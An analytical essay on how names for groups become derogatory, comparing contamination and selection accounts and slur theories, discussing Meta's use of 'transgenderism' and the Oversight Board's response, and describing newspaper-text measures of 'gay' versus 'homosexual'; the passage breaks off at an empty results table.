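Some of these words did not start out neutral. Stollznow dates "idiot" to the 14th century and "imbecile" to the 16th, so both were already old when doctors used them for grades of intellectual disability. The psychologist Henry Goddard introduced "moron" in 1910, taking it from a Greek word for "foolish". "Retarded" is a better example of contamination because it literally means "slowed", and doctors adopted it to replace harsher terms.

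Insults show how contempt for a group gets into a word. A boy who calls a clumsy friend "retarded" is comparing him to people with an intellectual disability, and the comparison is insulting only if both boys think little of those people. Such words have lasted longer in the names of things and institutions. Stollznow notes that some people still accept "handicapped" for parking spaces and "special" in "Special Olympics", though "handicapped" is mostly derogatory when it describes a person.

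On the contamination account, only a change in attitudes can stop the cycle. Pinker says in the 1994 essay, as quoted on the site WIST, that we will know we have achieved equality "when names for minorities stay put". A clumsier name might slow the cycle, since "person with an intellectual disability" is hard to shout across a playground. But speakers shorten long terms, as they did with "retard", so the protection is probably limited.

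Pinker's test can also mislead. A name might stay the same because people have stopped despising the group, or because nobody has proposed an alternative. It might also change for reasons unrelated to contempt. Burridge says that the Black Americans who campaigned for "African American" wanted to emphasise their historical roots, as names such as "Italian American" do.

### Selection and who still uses the old word

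The selection account explains a word's decline through the people who go on using it:

1. A group has an old name and a new one, and speakers know both.
2. Speakers who think well of the group, or who just want to be polite, are more likely to switch to the new name than hostile speakers are.
3. Hostile speakers therefore make up a growing share of those who still use the old name.
4. Listeners learn this and begin to hear the old name as a sign of hostility.
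5. Speakers who do not want to seem hostile now have a further reason to switch.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 speakers are hostile to a group and that everyone uses the old word, so 20 percent of its users are hostile. When a new word arrives, 90 percent of the 800 non-hostile speakers switch to it, but only 10 percent of the hostile speakers do.

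| | Hostile speakers | Other speakers | Hostile share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old word, before the switch | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Old word, after the switch | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| New word, after the switch | 20 | 720 | 3% |

The old word has gone from a poor sign of hostility to a fairly good one, though nobody's attitude has changed. The calculation behind this is Bayes' formula, which gives the probability that a speaker is hostile given that the speaker used the old word:

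P(hostile | old word) = P(old word | hostile) × P(hostile) / P(old word)

The vertical bar means "given". P(old word) is the share of all speakers who use the old word, hostile or not:

P(old word) = P(old word | hostile) × P(hostile) + P(old word | not hostile) × P(not hostile)

With the invented numbers, this gives 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), which is 0.18/0.26, or 0.69.

The result depends on how the two groups' switching rates differ. If 90 percent of the hostile speakers had switched as well, only 100 people would still use the old word, but 20 of them would be hostile, the same share as before. Rarity alone therefore does not make a word a sign of hostility. The arrival of a rival word also has little effect at first. If only 10 percent of the other speakers and none of the hostile ones have switched, 200 of the old word's 920 users are hostile, or 22 percent.

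The formula also explains why the same word can sound worse from one speaker than from another. Suppose that 20 percent of speakers over 70 are hostile, as before, but that only 10 percent of the hostile speakers and 20 percent of the others have switched to the new word. The probability that a speaker over 70 who uses the old word is hostile is then 22 percent, rather than 69 percent. A listener should therefore infer much less from "homosexual" when it is used by someone who learned it when newspapers required it than when it is used by a student.

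Even when 69 percent of the 260 people still using the old word are hostile, the other 80 mean no harm. A listener who treats the word as proof of hostility will therefore misjudge nearly a third of the people who use it.

### Keller on "Weib" and "Frau"

In 1990, the linguist Rudi Keller proposed a related explanation for German, based on politeness instead of hostility. "Weib", once the ordinary word for a woman, is now an insult, and "Frau", which once meant a noblewoman, has replaced it. Moeller, another linguist, notes that the two words refer to the same people today but that "Weib" always expresses the speaker's negative judgement.

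The linguist Damaris Nübling's 2011 critique, *Von der ‚Jungfrau‘ zur ‚Magd‘, vom ‚Mädchen‘ zur ‚Prostituierten‘*, presents Keller's argument at length. Keller thought a courtly tradition required men to be gallant to women, so a man in doubt would choose a word that was too grand over one that was too plain. Once enough men did this, the grand word became ordinary and the plain one became rude. Keller called this a form of inflation. The men wanted to honour women, and the decline of "Weib" was an unintended result.

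Nübling raises several objections. Women also had to address men politely, yet "Herr", the matching word for a man of high rank, did not become an insult. Most of the population never practised courtly gallantry, and words for women have declined in cultures without it. Inflation should also remove part of a word's meaning, as when "Frau" lost the idea of noble birth. It cannot explain why "Dirne", which had changed from "girl" to "maidservant", gained a sexual meaning from the 16th century and came to mean "prostitute".

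Nübling prefers to explain these changes by women's low status and the negative contexts in which people wrote about them. The evidence includes Stefan Blankenberger's 2003 thesis on the entries for "Frau", "Weib" and "Mann" in historical German dictionaries. In these entries, 72.5 percent of the judgements on women were negative, while 75 percent of those on men were positive. Dictionaries reflect their compilers' views, and men compiled all seven of the oldest ones that researchers examined, so the figures are only a rough guide to everyday speech. They still support the contamination account, since a learner who met "Weib" in such negative contexts would have come to associate the word with contempt.

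The linguist William Croft, whom Nübling quotes, combined the two accounts. He supposed that in a sexist society many remarks containing "Frau" are negative. Speakers who want to say something neutral or kind avoid the word and use "Dame" (lady) instead, so "Frau" is left with the negative remarks and gets worse. Bayes' formula applies here too if we count remarks instead of speakers, so the process works even when everyone uses both words and chooses between them according to mood. Nübling accepts that such avoidance speeds up a word's decline but denies that it is the original cause. This seems right for "Dirne", because avoidance can make a word more negative but cannot explain why the new meaning was sexual.

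### Nunberg and Bolinger on what a choice of word reveals

In *The Social Life of Slurs* (2016), the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg applies a version of the selection idea to slurs. He argues that a slur has the same meaning as its neutral counterpart and differs only in who uses it. In his words, "slurs are derogative because they're the words that racists use". A speaker who chooses a slur over the usual word claims a connection with the people who typically use it and with their attitudes.

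Nunberg modelled this on a university dean who told a newspaper that junior scholars who neglect research "ain't gonna get tenure". "Ain't" means the same as "isn't", but deans do not normally say it. By using it, the dean briefly talked like an ordinary working man, which Nunberg called ventriloquism, and so implied that the point was obvious to anyone.

Nunberg's account explains how an accepted word can become offensive without a change of meaning. In every setting, speakers have a default name for a group, the one they expect each other to use. Nunberg thought that default names have connotations too, but that speakers take the least personal responsibility for them. Once "black" had replaced "Negro" as the default, and "Asian" had replaced "Oriental", anyone who insisted on the older word was making a pointed choice.

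"Homosexual" took the place of older slang and was later replaced by "gay". Nunberg thought that an ordinary American in 1925 had only slang words such as "fairy" for gay men, so the first people to use "homosexual" in general conversation were rejecting the attitudes behind the slang. In a large newspaper archive, the number of articles containing the word rose from 9 in the 1920s to 18,139 in the 1980s. By then "gay" was replacing it, and "homosexual" was again a pointed choice, but with the opposite implication.

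The philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger gives the conditions for such an inference more exactly. According to Bolinger, in *The Pragmatics of Slurs*, a choice of word signals an attitude when all of these are true:

- People generally know that one expression is associated with the attitude.
- People generally know that another expression for the same thing is not.
- The speaker knows both facts and is free to choose either expression.

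On Bolinger's contrastive choice account, speakers signal an attitude by choosing one word when they could have used another. A man who calls his mother "my old lady" in polite company signals disrespect because he could have said "my mother". Someone quoting another person signals nothing, because they can't freely choose the words. Bolinger measures the strength of a signal by how much it changes the probability that the speaker holds the attitude. In the invented example, the old word raises that probability from 20 to 69 percent.

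Bolinger also describes how the signal moves from one word to the other. When a new polite term is rare, the people who use it stand out because they are rejecting the common attitude. As the term spreads, using it reveals less about the speaker, and the people who keep the old word begin to stand out instead. The process can also reverse. "Boche", an old French slur for Germans, has lost most of its force because hardly anyone uses it. Reclamation weakens a slur differently, by adding many friendly users to the hostile ones.

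In Bolinger's account, what a word signals depends on what people believe about its users, and those beliefs can be wrong. Bolinger imagines a community in which everyone associates a word with some attitude, although the only person who ever used it was a foreigner who did not hold that attitude. The word would still signal the attitude in that community. A word's reputation can therefore worsen faster than the actual attitudes of the people who use it, for instance after a few notorious speakers have used it.

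### Hess's objection to Nunberg

The philosopher Leopold Hess agrees with Nunberg that slurs are inseparable from the people who use them, but objects to his idea of ventriloquism. A racist who uses a racial slur is speaking in his own voice, not borrowing other people's way of talking as the dean was. Bigots come from every region and class, so they have no shared dialect for a speaker to imitate. Even if they had one, and the slur were its default word, Nunberg's account implies that the slur should convey nothing extra between two bigots, since both would expect it, yet it still conveys contempt.

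Hess also points out that ventriloquism has to be deliberate. If a speaker who is trying to sound educated lets "ain't" slip, listeners may guess at the speaker's background, but they will not think the speaker meant to imply anything. But a slur that slips out is as derogatory as one the speaker chose. Hess proposes instead that using a slur commits the speaker to treating the word as appropriate, whatever the speaker intended.

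Nunberg partly anticipated the objection about dialects. He said a word can belong to people who take part in a certain kind of talk and see their shared attitudes as part of their identity, even if they have no region or class in common. This answers the complaint that bigots are not a speech community, but it doesn't resolve the case of the two bigots alone.

The selection account does not depend on ventriloquism. The inference in the invented example holds whether or not the speaker meant to reveal anything, and a slip may be better evidence of an attitude than a considered remark. Bolinger's signals do not depend on the speaker's intentions either. Hess's objection is stronger against the claim that selection fully explains what a slur does. Learning that a speaker is probably hostile is different from being insulted, and a person can infer hostility from many things that are not insults,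 such as a vote or a silence.

### Words that did not get worse

Pinker's own list of words for toilets fits poorly with the contamination account. If the concept taints its names, the older names should be worse. But a commenter on the Language Hat post pointed out that "bathroom", "restroom" and "men's room" remain in use side by side, and that nobody seems insensitive for picking the older one. The selection account easily explains this. People who say "bathroom" and people who say "restroom" do not differ in their attitude to anyone, so the choice of word reveals nothing about the speaker's attitudes.

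Some euphemisms have lasted for centuries. Burridge notes that "pass away" dates from the 14th century and that "elderly", in use since the early 1600s, is still not disrespectful, although people avoid and disparage the subject of ageing. Matthew McGlone and colleagues argued in 2006 that familiar euphemisms survive because people process them without thinking, and found that people rated them as more polite than unusual ones. Burridge replies that an expression has to survive before it can become familiar, and suggests that vague words such as "elderly" last longer because they only hint at their subject, but admits that the survival of some euphemisms is still a mystery. The selection account doesn't explain the survival of "elderly" either, because the word has had rivals such as "senior citizen" since the 1930s. For the account to work, someone would have to show that people who say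 "elderly" think no worse of old people than those who choose another term.

Selection can more easily explain why "bisexual" has not become derogatory, since no rival term has drawn friendly speakers away and both friendly and hostile speakers still use it.

### Words that got worse without a replacement

Selection can begin only when speakers have another word to choose. "Retarded" became an insult while "mental retardation" was still the official diagnosis. Doctors, parents and bullies were all using the same word, so listeners could not tell from the word alone who was hostile. Its early decline therefore fits contamination better than selection. The later adoption of "intellectual disability" probably made the old term more derogatory, because doctors and parents stopped using it while bullies kept using it.

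Nunberg's best example, however, suggests that contempt for a group can give its name bad associations without making every use of the name an insult. "Sassenach" is the Gaelic name for the English, and given the history of the two peoples, Gaelic speakers in the 18th century presumably associated it with cruelty and arrogance. But it was the only name they had, so they also needed it to say anything good about the English. In Nunberg's view, it became derogatory only when Scots and Irish people used it in English, where they could have said "Englishman". The evidence is thin, because Nunberg inferred the Gaelic speakers' associations from history and did not cite their writings.

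Bolinger imagines a language whose only word for a group is a hateful one. A member of the group could still reasonably take offence at the word, either because of what everyone in that language community is known to think of the group or because the word is built from insulting parts. On this view, the offence would not come from the choice of word, so the contrastive choice account does not cover it.

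The two accounts are most plausible if they describe different stages. Contamination can give polite speakers a reason to want a new name, and selection can then make the old one much more derogatory. But speakers may also want a new name for other reasons, such as the wider scope of "transgender". If friendlier speakers adopt the new name first, the old one can become offensive even if it was not tainted to begin with.

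Selection alone would not keep the cycle going. If the last 260 speakers in the invented example also switched, 20 percent of the new word's users would be hostile, the same share as the old word had at the start. The new word would then start to get worse only if a third word appeared or if contempt for the group began to contaminate it.

Timing could help distinguish the two processes. If contamination is the main cause, the old word should start getting worse before many people have adopted a rival. If selection is the main cause, the old word should get worse as the rival spreads, while overall attitudes among users of either word stay the same. In the invented example, a researcher who tracked only the old word would see the hostile share of its users more than triple, but one who counted users of either word would find 200 hostile speakers before and after.

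### Who uses euphemisms

A direct test would require data on who adopts a new word and when. *A diachronic evaluation of gender asymmetry in euphemism* (Kapron-King and Xu, 2021) provides some related evidence by testing a claim, made by the linguists Otto Jespersen in 1922 and Robin Lakoff in 1977, that women use euphemisms more than men do. If they do, women might be driving the euphemism treadmill.

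Kapron-King and Xu compiled 106 pairs of a euphemism and a more direct term, such as "pass away" and "die", and counted both in four collections of text: Reddit posts, New York Times articles, and speeches in the Canadian Parliament and the US Congress. Together these cover 1951 to 2020. For each pair, they calculated

euphemism share = uses of the euphemism / (uses of the euphemism + uses of the direct term)

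This prevents a group from scoring higher just because it talks more about a delicate subject. They drew 25 random samples of equal size for each gender and year and compared the shares. Many pairs were too rare to analyse, which left 80 for the New York Times and 32 to 35 for each of the other collections.

Women did not use euphemisms at a higher rate than men. Most word pairs showed no clear difference between men and women, and some differences reversed between collections. On Reddit, women preferred "disabled" to "handicapped" more strongly than men did in half of the periods, but in the New York Times, men had the stronger preference in 64 percent of the periods. Men were more likely than women to choose "lady" over "woman" in three of the four collections for almost the whole time.

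The data have limits. Kapron-King and Xu inferred the gender of most writers and politicians from titles and first names, and discarded 46 percent of the New York Times data because they could not classify the author's gender. Editors and political parties may have evened out differences between writers, and none of the texts were private conversations, where Jespersen and Lakoff probably expected to find the effect. The list also treats "African American" as a euphemism for "black person", and "same-sex" as one for "gay", although "black" and "gay" are accepted terms.

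The study gives good reason to doubt the claim about women in public writing and speech, but it provides little evidence about how the cycle works. Kapron-King and Xu did not directly examine who leads in creating new euphemisms, though they think their result makes it unlikely that women generally do. That inference is uncertain, because women and men could use a word equally often today even if one group adopted it years earlier. They also did not measure anyone's attitude to the people or things named. To test the selection account, researchers would need to sort speakers by their attitude to a group, not by gender, and record when each speaker stopped using the old name.

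## When a word counts as derogatory, and who settles it

Some people who keep using an old name for a group know its bad reputation but think it undeserved. In *Contested Slurs*, Bolinger imagines an elderly neighbour who advises a small-business owner to hire "Orientals" because of their "incredible work ethic", and who also uses slurs for Chinese and Japanese people. When the owner asks her to avoid these words, she replies that she knows people find them offensive, but that she means nothing rude and the words themselves are not bad. In the story, she is sincere and feels no contempt for people of Asian descent.

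Bolinger calls people like the neighbour stubborn speakers. They are a harder case than people who use a slur by accident and accept correction. In 2017, the British MP Anne Marie Morris used an old idiom containing a racial slur in a remark about Brexit, then apologised and called the remark "totally unintentional". The neighbour has heard the correction and rejects it. She differs from a bigot, who knows that the word is insulting and sees nothing wrong with insulting the group. She agrees that insulting the group would be wrong but denies that the word is insulting.

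Speakers who keep using an older term when a new one is available can have respectable reasons. According to Bolinger, they may doubt that the new term covers the same people, dislike its grammar, or know members of the group who prefer the old one.

### Four features of derogatory words

Bolinger lists four features that theorists commonly accept:

- Derogatory autonomy: whether a word is derogatory is largely independent of the speaker's intentions.
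- Uptake independence: it is also largely independent of how the people present react. A slur remains derogatory when nobody minds, and "refrigerator" would not become derogatory if someone took offence at it.
- Social-context dependence: a word is derogatory because of its place in a community's practices, including its history, the stereotypes that go with it and the rules for using it.
- Locality: a word can be derogatory in one period or group of speakers and not in another.

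Each feature is plausible, but together they create a problem. Autonomy and uptake independence mean that neither the neighbour's good intentions nor a listener's indifference can settle what "Oriental" conveys. A community has to settle it, and locality allows for many communities. The neighbour may belong to a circle of people her age who all say "Oriental" and hear nothing wrong with it. She is right if that circle is the community that counts. Anyone who says she is wrong because the wider public counts instead has to explain why the public should overrule her circle when it cannot overrule speakers who lived a century ago.

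Communities can also disagree about a word while its use is still changing. For Bolinger, Colin Klein ran a preliminary analysis of terms such as "SJW" (short for "social justice warrior") in Reddit comments from 2007 to 2015. At first "SJW" was fairly rare and appeared in forums both friendly and hostile to such activists. As hostile forums used it more, it spread quickly to other forums, mostly in negative contexts, and friendly uses declined. Bolinger concludes that people from neighbouring forums could reasonably have disagreed at any stage about whether it was derogatory.

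### Why a later change leaves past uses alone

Bolinger argues that pejoration makes a word derogatory for later speakers but does not make earlier uses derogatory, because the community at the time determined the word's standing. The 1972 New York Times headline therefore did not become an insult when "homosexual" lost its standing. Likewise, if people eventually forget or reclaim a present-day slur, it will not be derogatory for them, although it is for us.

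An old text may still have been derogatory when it was written, because past communities were also divided over words. The marchers in 1972 already called themselves gay, and some of them may have found "homosexual" unfriendly. To judge an old use, we need to know its date, who was using the word at the time, and how the people it named regarded it. Locality also does not excuse someone who repeats an old phrase today as their own, because that person is speaking to present-day listeners.

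### Contempt as part of a word's meaning

One response to the neighbour is that she is mistaken about what the word means in English. According to semantic theories of slurs, contempt is part of the word's conventional meaning, so a speaker's good intentions cannot remove it. Bolinger compares this to "arthritis", which a speaker cannot make mean an ache in the thigh just by deciding to.

The philosopher David Kaplan held a view of this kind. He compared slurs with words such as "oops", whose meaning is a rule about when to use them, and thought that anyone who claims to use a slur in a non-derogatory sense is "making a linguistic error". Christopher Hom, another philosopher, argued that a society's racist institutions determine what a slur means, whatever the speaker intends. Both views easily explain derogatory autonomy.

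The main argument for semantic theories is that someone who thinks an ethnic slur is just a cute abbreviation does not fully understand it, even if they know exactly which people it names. This suggests that the contempt is part of what people learn when they learn the word. Hom also pointed out that "African Americans are African Americans" is trivially true, but if we replace the second name with a racial slur, most people reject the sentence as racist and false. If the slur meant the same as the neutral name, both sentences should be trivially true.

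In *Slurring Words*, Anderson and Lepore (2011) reply that people who reject the sentence with the slur would be just as unwilling to accept its negation, so those people are not treating it as an ordinary false statement. Anderson and Lepore use the same point against the idea that a slur asserts something bad about its target. If someone calls Binyamin by an anti-Jewish slur, the reply "No, he's not" denies only that he is Jewish and doesn't reject the contempt for Jews.

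A semantic theorist can answer that some meanings remain even when a sentence is denied. "It is false that John is British but brave" still suggests a contrast between being British and being brave, because "but" conveys the contrast without asserting it. The philosopher Timothy Williamson thought that slurs convey contempt in a similar way.

Anderson and Lepore's evidence from quotation is harder to answer. A quoted word normally refers to the word itself, not to what it means. "'Bachelor' has eight letters" is true, but replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man" makes it false. If a slur offended only through its meaning, quoting it should be harmless, but news presenters say "the N-word" even when they are obviously reporting someone else's speech. Hom replied that such words are so highly charged that our reactions to these cases may mislead us. That is possible, but semantic theorists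 also rely on people's reactions to slurs, so they need a reason to trust some reactions and not others.

### The prohibition account

Anderson and Lepore conclude that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, regardless of what they mean. Anyone who breaks the prohibition risks offending those who respect it. Because the prohibition covers the word itself, it also applies when the word is quoted or used in a denial. Members of the targeted group are usually exempt under some conditions, which is how Anderson and Lepore explain reclaimed uses.

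On this account, a word becomes a slur once "relevant individuals" declare it one. These are usually members of the group the word refers to, but Anderson and Lepore admit that it is hard to say who counts. "Colored" became prohibited both because of its history and because Black Americans wanted to choose their own name, although they had once used the word for themselves. Attempts to ban a word can fail. According to Anderson and Lepore, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called in 1988 for people to stop using "black", but many African Americans kept the word because they had good associations with it from phrases such as "Black Power".

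The account explains why quoted slurs can offend and why a word's standing can change quickly. It explains contempt less well, because a word can be taboo without insulting anyone, so a prohibition alone cannot explain why a slur demeans a group. Bolinger also observes that a word often becomes derogatory before people treat it as taboo. That could not happen if the taboo were what made the word derogatory. It seems more likely that people ban a word because it already conveys contempt, and that the ban then makes it more offensive.

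Anderson and Lepore also assume that a slur applies to exactly the same people as its neutral counterpart. Foster (2024), in *Busting the Ghost of Neutral Counterparts*, disputes this by comparing "chick flick" with "romantic comedy". Many people called the 2016 remake of *Ghostbusters* a chick flick, but presumably nobody called it a romantic comedy. Foster argues that ordinary bigots make similar exceptions, as when they say that someone is Jewish but deny that an anti-Jewish slur applies to that person. On Foster's account, paired terms such as "oriental" and "Asian" share many stereotypes and therefore apply to many of the same people, but not all. If Foster is right, a slur differs from its neutral counterpart in whom it applies to, as well as in being forbidden.

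### Which community sets the rules

Bolinger's main objection to semantic theories is that a speaker makes a linguistic error only by breaking the rules of a language, and it is unclear which language's rules the neighbour has broken. If her language consists of the meanings in her own head, she cannot be wrong about "Oriental". Some philosophers instead think that a chain of past uses fixes a word's meaning, much as it can fix whom a name refers to. She could then be wrong, but meanings would be too stable. "Colored" would still be neutral because it once was, and "queer" would still be an insult.

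The remaining option is to say that a language belongs to a community, but then someone has to decide who is in the community. Daniel Lassiter proposed that speakers belong with the people whose corrections they would accept. This works for learners, who accept correction, but the neighbour does not defer to the wider public about this word, so on Lassiter's test she speaks a slightly different dialect in which her use is correct.

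This is a strong objection to calling the neighbour incompetent. It matters less for notorious racial slurs, which have much the same status in nearly every English-speaking community. A semantic theorist could also accept that "Oriental" is neutral in one dialect and derogatory in another, but would then have to say that the neighbour insults nobody when she uses her own dialect and only risks being misunderstood.

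Bolinger thinks it is better to ask how the speaker can reasonably expect people to take the word. The example is Gus, a botanist who uses "nut" in the botanical sense, which excludes peanuts. Gus brings peanut brownies to his daughter's daycare and says that there are no nuts in them. He is right about what "nut" means among botanists, but he has a very good reason to speak differently, because a child with a peanut allergy could die. The neighbour likewise has a good reason to give up "Oriental", even if her friends use it neutrally. The comparison is also a reply to the argument about understanding. Someone who knows only the botanical sense of "nut" lacks important knowledge that speakers need, but nobody would conclude from this that peanuts are part of that sense.

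This can be reconciled with uptake independence because Bolinger is concerned with the settled expectations of the people with whom a speaker is connected through conversation, and one listener's reaction does not change those. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a racial slur at a Ku Klux Klan rally, which demeans Black people even if nobody there takes offence. Bolinger's approach can handle this case because people at the rally understand the word as contemptuous and approve of the contempt. The approach also has a less comfortable result, which Bolinger accepts. If neither the speakers in a group nor anyone connected with them takes a word to be derogatory, it is not derogatory there, even if strangers elsewhere would find it so.

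On this view, the targeted group's wishes carry extra weight. If its members have rejected a name, an outsider who keeps using it signals contempt by ignoring them. Bolinger thinks this can oblige speakers to follow the group's preference. As in the contrastive choice account, the argument depends on the speaker having had another word available. But it works best when the group's members agree, and they disagree about many identity terms.

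### A self-description, an old paper and a religious objection

Suppose a woman who transitioned in the 1980s calls herself "transsexual". If contempt were part of the word's meaning, she would be insulting herself or misunderstanding a word she has used for decades, and neither is believable. A semantic theorist would do better to say that the word also has a neutral sense. On the prohibition account, her membership in the group might exempt her from the ban, although she is not reclaiming an insult and may just have kept the word she learned.

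Bolinger sets aside how members use words for their own group, but the question about expected reactions is still useful here. When the woman describes herself, she can expect most listeners to hear a personal preference. If she calls a room of younger transgender people "transsexuals", she can expect many to object. Her belonging to the group does not settle the matter for them, because they belong to it too.

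The theories largely agree that "homosexuals" was not a derogatory word for patients in a medical paper from 1950. A semantic theorist can say that the word acquired its contempt later. No general prohibition on it was in force, and the author could expect other doctors to read it as a technical term. The paper's claims may still be demeaning. If the author calls the patients degenerate, that is an insult, and replacing "homosexuals" with "gay men" would not remove it. Anderson and Lepore make a similar distinction when they say that "thief" offends because of what it means and is not a slur.

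A speaker who prefers "homosexual" on religious grounds is closest to Bolinger's neighbour. Suppose he avoids "gay" because he believes it presents same-sex attraction as an identity, which his church rejects. He can say that nobody in his congregation hears contempt in "homosexual", so a semantic theorist will struggle to show that he is wrong about English. On Bolinger's view, his usage is safe only if nobody connected with him finds the word derogatory. That is unlikely, since some members of the congregation are probably gay or have gay relatives, and it is very unlikely if he speaks on the radio.

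He therefore has a reason to change his vocabulary, but also a reason not to, because he thinks saying "gay" would concede the point in dispute. Bolinger's claim that ignoring a group's preference signals contempt is weaker here than in the neighbour's case, because listeners who know his reasons could attribute his choice of word to doctrine. Other listeners will probably infer hostility, so he would at least do well to explain himself. Changing the word would not change his beliefs about same-sex relationships, just as the neighbour would still be stereotyping people if she praised the work ethic of "Asians".

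### "Transgenderism" in Meta's rules

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, writes rules for billions of people, so it cannot claim to be speaking only to people who share its vocabulary. On 7 January 2025, it revised its hate speech policy and renamed it *Hateful Conduct*. The policy defines hateful conduct as direct attacks on people, "rather than concepts or institutions", on the basis of characteristics such as race, sexual orientation and gender identity.

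Meta's revision added an exception to its ban on insults. Users may now allege that people are mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. Meta cited "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality" as a reason (quoted in the Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos*, 2025).

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Its ruling of 23 April 2025 concerned two posts that Meta had left up. In one, a woman confronts a transgender woman in a university bathroom, and in the other, a transgender girl wins a race. The majority upheld Meta's decisions, but a minority thought that both posts had broken the earlier rules and that Meta had a human rights responsibility to remove them.

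The ruling records no such split over "transgenderism". The Board objected that the word presents being transgender as "a question of ideology, rather than an identity", and told Meta that its rules had to be neutral to be legitimate. It suggested "discourse about gender identity and sexual orientation" instead. That wording would also replace "homosexuality", but the Board formally recommended that Meta remove only "transgenderism".

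The objection is especially strong against a policy that protects people but allows attacks on concepts, because people disagreed after Michael Knowles's speech about whether "transgenderism" refers to people or to a concept. By using the word in its own explanation, Meta appeared to take a side in that dispute.

However, the Board's wording would not change what users may post, because the exception already covers allegations about people. The Board addressed that problem in a separate recommendation, asking Meta to identify how the new rules might harm LGBTQIA+ people, reduce the risks and report on its progress every six months. GLAAD welcomed the call to remove the word but said the ruling also gave "terrible validation" to Meta's new approach to moderation.

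Meta's reply is in *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), its page about the case, updated in June 2025. The company promised to consider other wording but said that clarity "may sometimes require including language considered offensive to some". Clarity is a weak reason here, because Meta used "transgenderism" in its own voice to describe a public debate, and the same policy already contains the clear and neutral term "gender identity". It would be a good reason to list offensive words as examples when telling users and moderators what may or may not be posted. By Bolinger's test, Meta's position also became harder to defend after the ruling, because the company then knew how the word would come across to many readers.

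Meta has officially neither accepted nor rejected the Oversight Board's recommendation to remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy, although the headline of Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* suggests that it refused. In its report on the second half of 2025, published on 19 March 2026, Meta still listed its commitment as "Assessing Feasibility", with the work "In Progress", and again said that clear rules might include "potentially offensive terminology". Meta must follow the Board's decisions about individual posts, but not its policy recommendations. According to The Advocate's *Meta continues using transphobic company language despite its Oversight Board's warning*, the word was still in the policy about a year after the recommendation, and Meta did not answer the magazine's questions about when it would decide.

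## Measuring pejoration in newspapers and surveys

If a word's standing depends on how a community takes it, as Bolinger argues, researchers should be able to measure it. They can examine the words that surround an identity term in a large body of text, or run survey experiments that ask the same question about a group but vary the group's name. Researchers have done both for "homosexual", and the text results are clearer than the survey results.

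Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, studied dehumanisation, the treatment of people as less than human, in New York Times articles from January 1986 to December 2015. Their measures also detect pejoration because they show whether a word's contexts have become more negative.

They extracted every paragraph that contained a term such as "gay", "lesbian", "homosexual" or "transgender", outside sections such as theatre and film. This gave them 93,977 paragraphs, with the fewest in 1986 (1,144) and the most in 2012 (5,924). They left out "queer" and "trans", which mostly had other senses in the earlier years. They kept opinion articles and quotations, because a newspaper's choice of whom to quote is part of how it portrays a group. They also measured "American" for comparison, to check whether any trend was just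 a change in the newspaper's general style.

### How the measures work

The simplest measure is paragraph valence. It relies on the NRC VAD lexicon, a list of 20,000 English words that people have rated from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). A program looks up each word of a paragraph and averages the scores it finds:

paragraph valence = sum of the scores / number of words with a score

A paragraph with three scored words at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 therefore has a valence of 0.6. This measure cannot separate the writer's attitude from the subject matter, so "A violently attacked B" gets a low score even if the writer sympathises with B.

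To get closer to the writer's attitude, Mendelsohn and colleagues used a second lexicon, which estimates how the writer regards the subject and object of each of 900 verbs. The scores for "attack" are −0.6 for the attacker and 0.23 for the victim. A program found every combination of subject, verb and object in which the subject or object included "gay", "homosexual" or a similar term, then averaged the scores. This method is more precise but uses very little of the text. In 2015, only 39 such combinations included "homosexual".

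The third approach uses word embeddings, which the researchers trained on the whole newspaper:

1. They trained one set of embeddings on all thirty years.
2. They used it as the starting point for a separate set for each year.
3. They combined the singular and plural of each label, such as "gay" and "gays", into one list of numbers, weighted by frequency.
4. They found the 500 words closest to the label in each year.
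5. They averaged the valence scores of those words.

Closeness here means cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For the numerator, we multiply the matching numbers in the two vectors and add up the results. For the denominator, we multiply the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. Words can be neighbours of "gay" in this sense without appearing beside it in a sentence.

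Mendelsohn and colleagues used the same arithmetic to measure associations with disgust and vermin. They averaged the embeddings of more than thirty words and word stems connected with moral disgust, such as "sin" and "pervert", and measured how close each label was to that average. They did the same with words for vermin, such as "rats" and "cockroaches". This method can detect associations that nobody states. No Times writer directly compared LGBTQ people to vermin, and the comparison appears in only three paragraphs, all of which criticise it.

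Two more measures concern agency, a person's control over their own actions. One is the share of cases in which the label is the subject of a verb that implies control, such as "searched" rather than "waited". The other is the 500 neighbours' average score for dominance, meaning how powerful or weak a word seems.

### "Gay" and "homosexual" move apart

Each word's ten nearest neighbours show the difference most vividly. The researchers removed proper names, rare words, other LGBTQ terms and forms of "heterosexual" from these lists.

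| Year | Neighbours of "gay" | Neighbours of "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | homophobia, women, feminist, vigilante, vigilantism, suffrage, sexism, a.c.l.u., amen, queer | premarital, abortion, sexual, sex, promiscuity, polygamy, anal, intercourse, consenting, consensual |
| 2000 | interracial, openly, homophobia, unwed, ordination, premarital, abortion, antigay, discrimination, marriagelike | premarital, openly, deviant, interracial, promiscuity, immoral, sexual, criminalizing, polygamy, consensual |
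| 2015 | interracial, sex, couples, mormons, marriage, closeted, equality, abortion, unmarried, openly | premarital, sexual, bestiality, pedophilia, adultery, infanticide, abhorrent, sex, feticide, fornication |

In 1986, "gay" was close to words about civil rights, and "homosexual" to words about sex. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that AIDS coverage may explain the association with sex. The Supreme Court also ruled that year that the Constitution did not protect homosexual relations between consenting adults, which probably contributed. By 2015, "gay" was close to words about marriage, while most of the words closest to "homosexual" named things that many people consider sins or crimes.

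Ten words are too few to establish a trend, so the main results use all the measures. On every measure, "homosexual" appeared in worse contexts than "gay" over the thirty years, with p-values below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. The changes over time were less consistent across measures.

| Measure | "Gay", 1986–2015 | "Homosexual", 1986–2015 | "Homosexual", last 15 years |
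|---|---|---|---|
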